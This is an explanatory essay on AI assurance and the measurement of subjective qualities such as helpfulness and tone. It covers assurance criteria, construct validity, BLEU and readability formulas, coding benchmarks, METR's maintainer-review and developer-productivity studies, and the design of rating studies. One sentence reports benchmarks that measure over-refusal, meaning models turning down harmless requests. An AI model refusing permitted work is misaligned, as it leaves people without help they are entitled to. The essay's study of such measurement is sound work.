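# Measuring subjective qualities of AI systems and the limits of objective metrics in assurance

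## Assurance and what makes a quality subjective

AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system deserves trust, assessing that evidence, and reporting it to the people who rely on the system. An independent party often does this work. The practice grew out of accountancy, where outside auditors check a company's books so that investors don't have to rely on the company's word. Fields such as cyber security and quality management have since adapted it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating.

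Some properties of an AI system, such as how long it takes to reply, are easy to measure. *Subjective qualities*, such as helpfulness, good style or a fitting tone, are harder to measure because whether a reply has them depends partly on the text and partly on how readers respond to it. These qualities are awkward for assurance professionals, who check claims against a standard, because it is not obvious what the standard would be.

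### The five elements of an assurance engagement

Suppose a bank puts a chat assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. The assistant runs on a language model, a system that produces text in response to text. The bank claims that the assistant replies within two seconds, states the refund rules correctly, is helpful, and has the right tone. A consumer group wants to know whether to believe the bank, and an outside firm agrees to check the claims.

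The extended version of *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), takes its model of assurance from accounting and lists five elements. The first is a relationship between three parties: the responsible party (the bank), the practitioner (the outside firm) and the user of the assurance (the consumer group). Under the international standard for such work, the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, the practitioner cannot be either of the others. The second element is an agreed subject matter that an assessor can identify and evaluate consistently. The third is suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks to evaluate it against. The fourth is evidence, which the practitioner must collect in sufficient quantity and quality. The fifth is a conclusion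 that conveys how much assurance the evidence gives.

It is difficult to find suitable criteria for a claim about tone. The CDEI wants criteria that allow "reasonably consistent measurement and evaluation", within the context of professional judgement. The accountants' institute ICAEW advises that criteria should be relevant to the decisions of the report's readers, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable, meaning that similarly qualified practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. It excludes vague descriptions of expectations and "judgments of an individual's experiences". Under its test for regulations, a rule is probably too vague if two materially different accounts of the same matter could both count as properly prepared under it. "Its tone is right" fails this test, since one firm could report that the tone is right because it is courteous,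 and another that it is wrong because it is stiff, without either making a mistake.

On a strict reading, then, half of the bank's claims are beyond assurance. But the same guidance uses customer satisfaction as an example of a subject matter, and satisfaction is surely subjective. ICAEW suggests that one assessor might count the complaints that the company resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after the first. Either count is consistent enough, but they measure different things, and ICAEW leaves the choice to the circumstances of the engagement. An assessor can nearly always make a subjective claim checkable by replacing it with something countable, but it is much harder to establish that the count still measures what the report's reader cares about.

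### A spectrum of techniques, and four claims on it

The CDEI arranges assurance techniques along a spectrum by how much room they leave for judgement. Impact assessments are at one end. They are structured attempts to anticipate what a system will do to people, privacy or the environment. Assessors cannot observe harms that have not happened yet, so they have to draw on expertise and subjective judgement, but they can still standardise the process. The Canadian government's version, as the CDEI described it in 2021, had 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation for departments that planned to automate a decision. Formal verification, at the other end, proves mathematically that a system meets a requirement. It suits matters that people can measure objectively and with a high degree of certainty. The CDEI calls it ineffective where the subject matter is "ambiguous, subjective or uncertain",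 and adds that nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. Bias audits, compliance audits, certification and performance testing fall between the two. The UK government's later guide keeps the spectrum and recommends using several techniques together.

An AI system does not necessarily have a single place on this spectrum. The four claims about the bank's assistant call for quite different techniques, even though they all concern the same stream of replies.

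Performance testing can check the two-second claim, but the bank must first decide whether the clock stops at the first or last word of the reply, and whether every reply must meet the limit or only 99 in 100. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) makes the same point about a person's height, which looks like the simplest of measurements. Somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a wheelchair user the sitting height may be the one that matters. Such measurements are objective in practice because, once people have made these decisions and written them down, it no longer matters much who does the measuring.

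The refund rules are written down. An assessor still needs some judgement, because a reply can be accurate word for word but omit the exception that applies to the customer. But when two assessors disagree, they can usually settle it by checking the rules.

There is no such document for helpfulness. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the rules do not allow, and the assistant explains this clearly and correctly. The customer may well say the assistant did not help, while the bank's complaints team, which has avoided a phone call, says it did. Tone is even harder to judge. A cheerful "All sorted!" is fine when a replacement card is in the post but dreadful when a widow has just closed her husband's account.

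### Three things "subjective" can mean

People may mean any of three things when they call a quality subjective, and an assessor needs to know which, because the remedies differ.

Judgments of a quality may vary from person to person. When two customers read the same reply in the same circumstances, one may find it friendly and the other fawning. An assessor can deal with this by asking more people, choosing them carefully, and reporting the spread of their answers as well as the average.

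The verdict on a reply such as "All sorted!" may vary with the situation, even if every judge would agree once they knew what the situation was. Recruiting more judges does not help. The assessor has to name the situations that the claim covers and test the assistant in each.

A quality may also be subjective because people haven't agreed what the word covers. Jacobs and Wallach call such a concept "essentially contested": people understand it in several ways, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. Their main case is fairness, but they put quality in the same class, and they criticise earlier work on fair selection for assuming that a person's "true quality" can be read off from data. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives a milder example. A software engineer may want to know a model's mathematical ability in order to predict its accuracy in an application, while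 a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking, and the two may not mean the same thing by the phrase. If the bank uses "helpful" to mean that the query is closed, and its customers use it to mean that the problem is solved, somebody has to decide which meaning applies, because neither a larger survey nor a more careful description of the setting will show which one the bank has claimed.

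A quality can depend on people's responses even when those responses are largely the same, so a subjective judgement need not be a private whim. If the assistant answers a report of a stolen card with a joke about careless customers, almost everyone will find the tone wrong, but it is wrong only because of how people take it. People can also disagree about objective matters, as when two clerks dispute a refund rule that the bank has published in plain words. So we cannot tell whether a matter is subjective just from whether people agree about it.

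### Construct, proxy, reliability, validity

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, ideology and social class, and their vocabulary is useful here. The *construct* is the quality one wants to measure, such as helpfulness. A *proxy* is something easier to measure that stands in for it, such as the share of customers who press a thumbs-up button. Kearns (2025), in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates the difference with mathematics. Users care more about whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes, than about how it scores on a particular set of problems.

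A plausible proxy can badly mislead. Some US health systems use models to select the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. But people with poor access to doctors have low costs however ill they are. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis of one such model, which found that only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

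*Reliability* is how far repeated measurement, or another rater, gives the same result. In classical test theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from the true scores:

X = T + E, ρ = σ²(T) / σ²(X)

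Asking more questions raises reliability. If one question has reliability ρ, then k equally good questions together have reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so four questions with a reliability of 0.5 each make a test with a reliability of 0.8. As an example of low reliability, Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model scored his effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

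*Validity* is how far evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct, for a given use. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. The same thumbs-up rate at the bank might be fair evidence that customers feel well treated but poor evidence that they received sound advice.

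*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. For example, if you measure someone's height a hundred times with an unbiased ruler, the average approaches the true height. But on dating profiles, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. A larger sample of profiles makes the average more precise without removing this bias. Panels of judges can have the same problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) considers raters who score an AI agent's conversations with simulated customers. If the simulated customers do not behave like real ones, the raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

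Messick named two threats to validity and thought both were at work in every assessment. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the assessment leaves out part of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that the score also reflects something outside the construct. The thumbs-up rate has both faults. It leaves out customers who gave up and closed the window, and those who followed bad advice and discovered the mistake a month later. It also reflects whether customers got good news, so an assistant that promises doubtful refunds may outscore one that correctly refuses them.

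Messick acknowledged that what counts as irrelevant is open to dispute. One might treat skill at communicating mathematics as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the target in a test of "mathematical power", which American mathematics teachers defined to include communication. Similarly, someone has to define helpfulness before any statistical technique can determine whether warmth contaminates a helpfulness score or is part of being helpful.

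### From a loose word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* by adapting a four-level scheme from political science. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition and its observable signs. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures for obtaining a value, such as instructions to raters and rules for adding up marks. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers. Their example is text that demeans social groups. They choose some groups, adopt a definition, and draw on linguistics and psychology for patterns to look for, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. Then they count the patterns in each output and add up the counts.

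Applying the scheme to the bank's fourth claim shows that every step involves a choice of values. To start with the definition, the bank might decide that the right tone is polite, plain and calm. Leaving out warmth will suit customers who find reassurance patronising but disappoint those who want it. It also matters who helps write the definition. Wallach and colleagues imagine disabled people objecting that a definition of demeaning text misses the habit of calling them "inspirational", which an outsider might take for praise.

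Building the instrument requires choosing raters and a way to combine their scores. Linguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the affected groups know from experience what is hurtful, and paid crowdworkers are probably cheapest. Each panel may produce a different score. How to combine the scores is a moral choice, though it may look technical. If the bank reports an average tone score, a thousand pleasant exchanges about opening hours will outweigh a handful in which the assistant humiliated someone in debt. Reporting the worst one per cent of conversations would give that handful much more weight.

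Next, someone has to choose which conversations to score. A random sample will include very few conversations about bereavement. The bank must sample by how often a situation occurs, by how much is at stake in it, or by some mixture of the two.

The last step is using the number. Wallach and colleagues hold that checking validity includes looking at the consequences of measurement. They concede that there is no definitive answer to how valid a measurement must be, but say the bar should rise with the stakes. Much of what follows depends on one use, which is training language models. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then often train it further by having it write replies, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that the kinds of reply that scored well become more likely. A score used this way is a *reward signal*, and any fault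 in it can pass into the model's behaviour.

Choices like these are easy to overlook once they are written as formulas. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that such a tool cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. The two sides were using statistics to argue about which kind of unfairness is worse, and the people with the most to lose were the least able to follow the argument.

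Not everyone thinks this care is worth the trouble. Wallach and colleagues report hearing that current evaluations may be flawed but "kind of work". They reply that this is no longer good enough for widely used systems, but they assert this more than they argue for it. Studies of the tests themselves give better grounds for doubting current evaluations.

### What benchmark builders do in practice

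Most published measurements of language models come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test items with a method of scoring the answers. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, typically for targets such as "harmlessness". About two benchmarks in five therefore had a broadly accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of validity, even though the reviewers could count an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most benchmarks (81.3%) used exact matching against a stored answer, while 13.0% used human ratings.

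These percentages also depend on reviewers' judgement. On the 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, which is moderate on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Even so, the 16% figure would have to be far off for the true figure to be satisfactory.

While Bean and colleagues examined what benchmark builders wrote, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how benchmarks rank models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to formatting. Tests of the same quality should rank models more similarly than tests of different qualities. But "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with each other. Safety benchmarks that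 shared a label, such as bias or refusal, often had near-zero or negative correlations. A shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or a language model acting as judge) predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively.

Desai and colleagues caution that two sound bias benchmarks could correlate weakly, because bias may have several parts that do not vary together. Some distinctions still hold up well. Benchmarks for over-refusal, or turning down harmless requests, had a strong negative correlation with benchmarks for refusing harmful ones, as their designers intended.

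The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, is harder to justify. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, the accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In recent commercial releases, this score is often the only bias result the developer reports.

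## Scores computed from outputs and outcomes

Once people have decided what to count, a computer can produce some scores without anyone judging the output. These scores are usually reliable, but their validity is often a concern because some capture far more of the quality they are meant to measure than others do.

### Times, exact answers, proofs and tests

Response time is the clearest case. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) relays measurements of Claude Fable 5.2, a language model from Anthropic. In benchmark runs, the model took more than four minutes to begin a reply and averaged 45 minutes per task. It would fail the bank's two-second claim at whatever point the bank stopped timing. These measurements don't settle whether 45 minutes is too long. O'Shei thinks the wait is acceptable for overnight analysis of legal documents, but not for someone sitting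 at a screen.

Exact answers are almost as easy to score. If a customer asks how many days the bank allows for a refund claim, a program can compare the model's answer with a stored one. The program may mark "seven" wrong because the stored answer is "7", but a programmer can easily fix that.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal logic. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. After that, the proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, although mathematicians may still disagree about whether it is elegant or instructive.

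For computer code, the usual method is a functional test, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The standard benchmark metric, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, the usual estimate is:

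pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that passes with 3 of its 10 attempts scores 30% when k is 1 and 92% when k is 5. The higher figure is fair for a programmer who can run the tests and discard the failures. A bank customer sees one reply and has no tests to run, so only the lower figure would be much use to them.

All these methods rely on people agreeing what success is before any scoring starts. That is much harder when the output is ordinary prose.

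### Word overlap

Machine translation researchers faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. A sentence has many good translations, and having people read every output was slow and expensive. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed comparing a program's translation with one or more human translations and counting the words and phrases the translations share.

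The count uses *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. The n-gram precision, pₙ, is the share of the n-grams in the program's output that also occur in a reference. A word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so an output that repeats "the" seven times gains little. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so the formula includes a brevity penalty, BP:

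BLEU = BP × exp[(1/N) × (log p₁ + … + log p_N)]

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output, r is the length of the reference, and N is usually 4. The first line is the geometric mean of the precisions, multiplied by the penalty.

Suppose the reference is "The refund takes seven days", and the bank's assistant replies "The refund takes seventy days". Four of the reply's five words match, as do two of its four pairs of adjacent words. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and with N = 2 the reply scores √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63. The reply "Expect your money within a week" is correct, but it shares no word with the reference and scores 0. The fragment "The refund" has perfect precision, but the brevity penalty cuts its score to 0.22.

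With the usual N = 4, the wrong reply would also score 0, because it has no four-word run in common with the reference. BLEU was designed to avoid this problem by pooling the counts over a whole set of sentences, and it was never meant to judge a single one. It was also meant to be used with several references. Extra references would raise the score of the reply about a week, if someone thought to write one like it, but they cannot lower the precision of the reply about seventy days.

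Papineni and colleagues tested whether BLEU tracks human judgement by comparing translations from five sources, three programs and two people. They found a correlation of 0.99 with raters who knew only English, but five sources are very few, and the people were well ahead of the programs. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn described an Arabic–English evaluation in which the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. They argued that a better BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

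In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems during development, but not to judge individual texts or anything other than translation. BLEU and similar scores did especially badly on chat. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), Liu, Lowe and colleagues found that the scores correlated only weakly with human ratings of replies in Twitter conversations, and not at all in technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. This is roughly what one would expect, since a translation has to keep the meaning of its source text, while a good reply can take the conversation in many directions.

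Translation researchers have largely moved on to neural networks that learn to predict human ratings. The 2022 report on the field's annual comparison of metrics had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title, because the learned metrics matched human ratings more closely. These metrics can score a translation without a human rater only because they were trained on ratings people gave earlier.

Readability formulas are older still and even simpler. Rudolf Flesch published the best-known one in 1948:

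Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text. "The refund takes seven days" scores 83, which counts as easy, but so do the same words in reverse order, "Days seven takes refund the." The formula is still somewhat useful for sorting ordinary prose, because difficult texts tend to have longer words and sentences, but it is a poor guide to rewriting. Duffy and Kabance, in *Testing a Readable Writing Approach to Text Revision* (1982), simplified the words and sentences of passages and found little practical gain in comprehension. Splitting a sentence can even make it harder to follow if it removes the "because" that connected the two halves. An assessor could reasonably use such a formula to find replies that need a closer look, but a good score would be weak evidence that the bank's customers understand the replies.

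### How well tests measure function

Of all complex work, software is the best suited to computed scores, because an assessor can run it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each project's *maintainers*, the people in charge of it, decide which changes to merge. Each task gives an AI system a real report of a fault or missing feature, and hidden tests from the project determine whether the system's change resolves it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have screened.

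Passing these tests is good evidence that a change works, but some faulty changes also pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen the benchmark, added stricter tests and examined 100 AI-written changes that had passed the original tests but failed the new ones. It attributed 47% of the failures to logic errors and 35% to incomplete fixes, which typically handled the main case but missed unusual ones. It also found that the stricter tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required features specific to the official solution, so they could reject a change that worked.

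*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) used manual review, with help from AI agents, to check 60 changes that the stricter tests had marked wrong and 30 that they had marked correct. Eight of the 60 were correct. Seven of these had failed over details not specified in the task, such as the wording of a message, and the eighth had failed because the test was broken. Three of the 30 were wrong because they failed on inputs that no test had tried.

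Newer benchmarks can have the same problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark. In one, five software engineers examined each suspicious task, and they judged 249 tasks broken. The other, by AI agents and a researcher, found 200. Some tests were too strict and others too lax, and some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

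Functional tests are still a reasonable method. The reviewers could show that a test was wrong by pointing to an input or a missing requirement, whereas nobody can show as clearly that a verdict on style is wrong. But an assurer who relies on a pass rate should have a sample of both passes and failures checked by hand.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

A working code change can still be unwelcome because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions, or lacks documentation that the next programmer will need. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how often this happens.

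METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's changes passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the changes and found that none could be merged as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Of those four, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other code quality problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly.

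The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original maintainers had taken to do the whole task. METR called these estimates very rough. The sample was tiny, the projects had unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Still, apart from failures of core function, faults were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed, so the test results gave little indication of quality.

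*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, March 2026) corrects most of these weaknesses. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They either accepted each one or asked for revisions, and gave a reason.

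Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They approved only 68% of these, and METR divided every approval rate by this baseline. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model scored 50%. All the human-written changes pass the benchmark's tests, so the test scores needed no such correction.

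After the correction, the models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, compared with 34.9 points without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the noise in the maintainers' decisions. When METR also counted changes that maintainers judged more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores from the maintainers were still about half their test scores.

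The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. Sampling error alone could put the true approval rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would turn a raw score of 34% into an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes about as often as good human ones. Maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. The low approval rate therefore does not mean that they thought a third of the human work was bad.

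METR does not claim that the models are unable to satisfy maintainers, because they had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the figures do not describe the models of late 2026. METR found some sign that approval was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared among models that were the best when released.

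Evidence about later models is thinner, but it also suggests that a model can pass more tests without writing better code. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of two families, Claude and DeepSeek. The newer models solved more tasks. On tasks that both models in a family had solved, two programs that scan code for faults and poor maintainability found no consistent improvement. These scanners are also proxies, and most of the differences that one of them recorded were exactly zero, so it may have been too insensitive to detect an improvement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two at the top of the group's index of benchmark results, met its standard for employees.

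Tests can check for some of the problems that reviewers raise. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned maintainers' comments into tests. In one example, a contributor's code for the Pydantic project worked as intended, but a reviewer objected that it would break programs written for the existing version, which a test can detect. Across 303 tasks built around such requirements, 221 of the 644 AI repairs that passed the functional tests violated the reviewer's requirement, even though the AI had been told what it was.

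He and colleagues have thus moved part of the maintainer's judgement into a computed score. To do so, they had to discard comments about naming, formatting and documentation, along with any that were vague or impossible to verify. The discarded comments cover much of what people mean by good style. FrontierCode, a benchmark for whether a maintainer would merge a change, assesses some of this with written criteria.

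### When an outcome corrects a feeling

The maintainers caught problems that a computed score had missed. Sometimes a measurement instead shows that people's impressions were wrong. An assessor can also measure what happened to the people who used the system, rather than its output.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial for METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and who supplied 246 real tasks. For each task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers defined the effect as:

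S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts also predicted large savings. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% longer.

The trial corrected the developers through random assignment, not through more accurate timing. The times came mostly from the developers' own records of each task, but no developer could do the same task both ways and compare, so random assignment had to provide that comparison.

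Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not hold for other developers or later tools. METR (2025) later said that people's poor estimates of their own speed-up were a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. The slowdown did not last, so METR was right to put less weight on it.

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with a range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

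METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 20% speed-up under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR wrote that recent models materially speed developers up, but this kind of trial had become unreliable.

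One way to avoid this problem is to compare two AI systems, so that nobody has to work without one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compared the models on only one task and did not test either against working without AI.

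Surveys are cheaper than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI may help a researcher quickly build a dashboard that was hardly worth building. Both figures could be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR could inspect the work behind two extreme claims, and it was confident that both respondents had overstated their gains.

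The choice of outcome therefore matters as much as the randomisation. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports a study which found that developers with AI tools can write much more code, but their releases of new software do not keep pace. Counting lines of code would therefore show a larger gain than counting finished products. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for such trials, warns that completion time may be a poor measure of things like the quality of reasoning, trust or creativity.

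Even when an independent assessor has good access, the answer can depend on such choices. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as roughly a doubling of the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how far the result extends to messier work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

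The bank could use the method to check its claim that the assistant is helpful. It could offer the assistant to a random half of the customers who contact it, send the rest to its staff, and find out a week later whose problem had been solved. This would show whether the assistant leaves customers pleased but no better off, which thumbs-up ratings would miss. A trial would be much less useful for checking the claim about tone. That claim is about how customers would take the replies, so if a bereaved customer found one callous, the bank cannot correct that impression by measuring something else.

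## Ratings by people and what their disagreement means

The natural way to check the bank's claim about tone is to show customers some replies and ask them to rate the tone. Collecting scores is fairly easy, but it is harder to know whether one person's 4 means much the same as another's, and what to conclude when one customer gives a reply a 5 and another gives it a 1.

### How a rating study works

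Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of such ratings and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on rating projects. They found that researchers make many choices that can affect the result, and that published studies often don't report these choices.

One of these choices is how much text to show raters at a time. An interviewee had studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where the speakers kept interrupting each other and raters could not tell whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team settled on longer passages because it expected raters to agree more. But this meant that a remark a lawyer repeated three times counted only once, even though repetition affects listeners. Similarly, if the bank's raters see only single replies, they will miss how irritating it is to get the same cheerful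 phrase ten times in one conversation.

All ten interviewees had found it hard to choose raters. The bank could ask its own staff, paid crowdworkers or actual customers. Staff know the most about banking, but their knowledge can lead them to read more into a text than it says. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had medical experts and crowdworkers mark which relation, such as "causes", a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence said only that a physician had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked "causes" because they knew it to be true, while the crowdworkers read the sentence more literally and did not. Across all the relations, the crowd was right 81% of the time and the experts 79%. Similarly, someone from the bank's complaints team may find a curt refusal clear because they already know the rule behind it. For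 a claim about customers, it is better to ask customers, including some who have been bereaved or in debt.

The assessor then writes the question, the scale and the instructions. The question might be "How suitable is the tone of this reply for this customer?", with answers from 1 (very unsuitable) to 5 (very suitable). The instructions should make clear whether to mark down a reply that politely refuses a refund, and they have to be short enough for people to read.

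Each rater then judges the replies, preferably alone and in random order. The assessor usually mixes in a few replies whose correct rating is obvious, to catch anyone who isn't paying attention. Finally, the assessor decides whose ratings to keep and how to combine them, most often by averaging them.

### What an average assumes and hides

A 1-to-5 scale puts replies in order. If a customer gives one reply 4 and another 3, we know which one the customer thinks is better, but not by how much. The step from 3 to 4 may be smaller than the step from 4 to 5.

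The numbers assigned to the categories can change the result. Suppose three customers rate reply A 3, 3 and 5, and reply B 4, 4 and 4. B wins, with an average of 4 against 3.67. But if these customers think "very suitable" is far better than "suitable", 7 would be a fairer number for the top category than 5. Using 7 keeps the categories in the same order, but A now averages 4.33 and wins.

The median, or middle rating, avoids this problem. It is 3 for A and 4 for B with either numbering. But it is coarse, so many replies would tie. Averages are safe to compare in the common case where, at every point of the scale, one assistant's share of ratings at or above that point is at least as large as the other's. Its average will then be at least as high however the points are spaced. Otherwise, an assessor can try a few different spacings and see whether the conclusion changes.

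An average also doesn't show how far people disagree. A reply rated 3, 3, 3, 3 and one rated 5, 5, 1, 1 both average 3, but the first is mediocre and the second delights half the customers and offends the other half. The sample variance, which is based on squared distances from the average, is 0 for the first reply and 5.33 for the second.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, treat the points of a scale as equally spaced when they calculate variance. They also propose an *opposition index*, which is meant to pick out replies that split people into two camps:

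Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Here P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters who choose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. If 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high, the index is 0 for the mediocre reply and 1 for the divisive one. It is also 1 for ratings of 4, 4, 2 and 2, so it shows that raters are on opposite sides but not how far apart they are.

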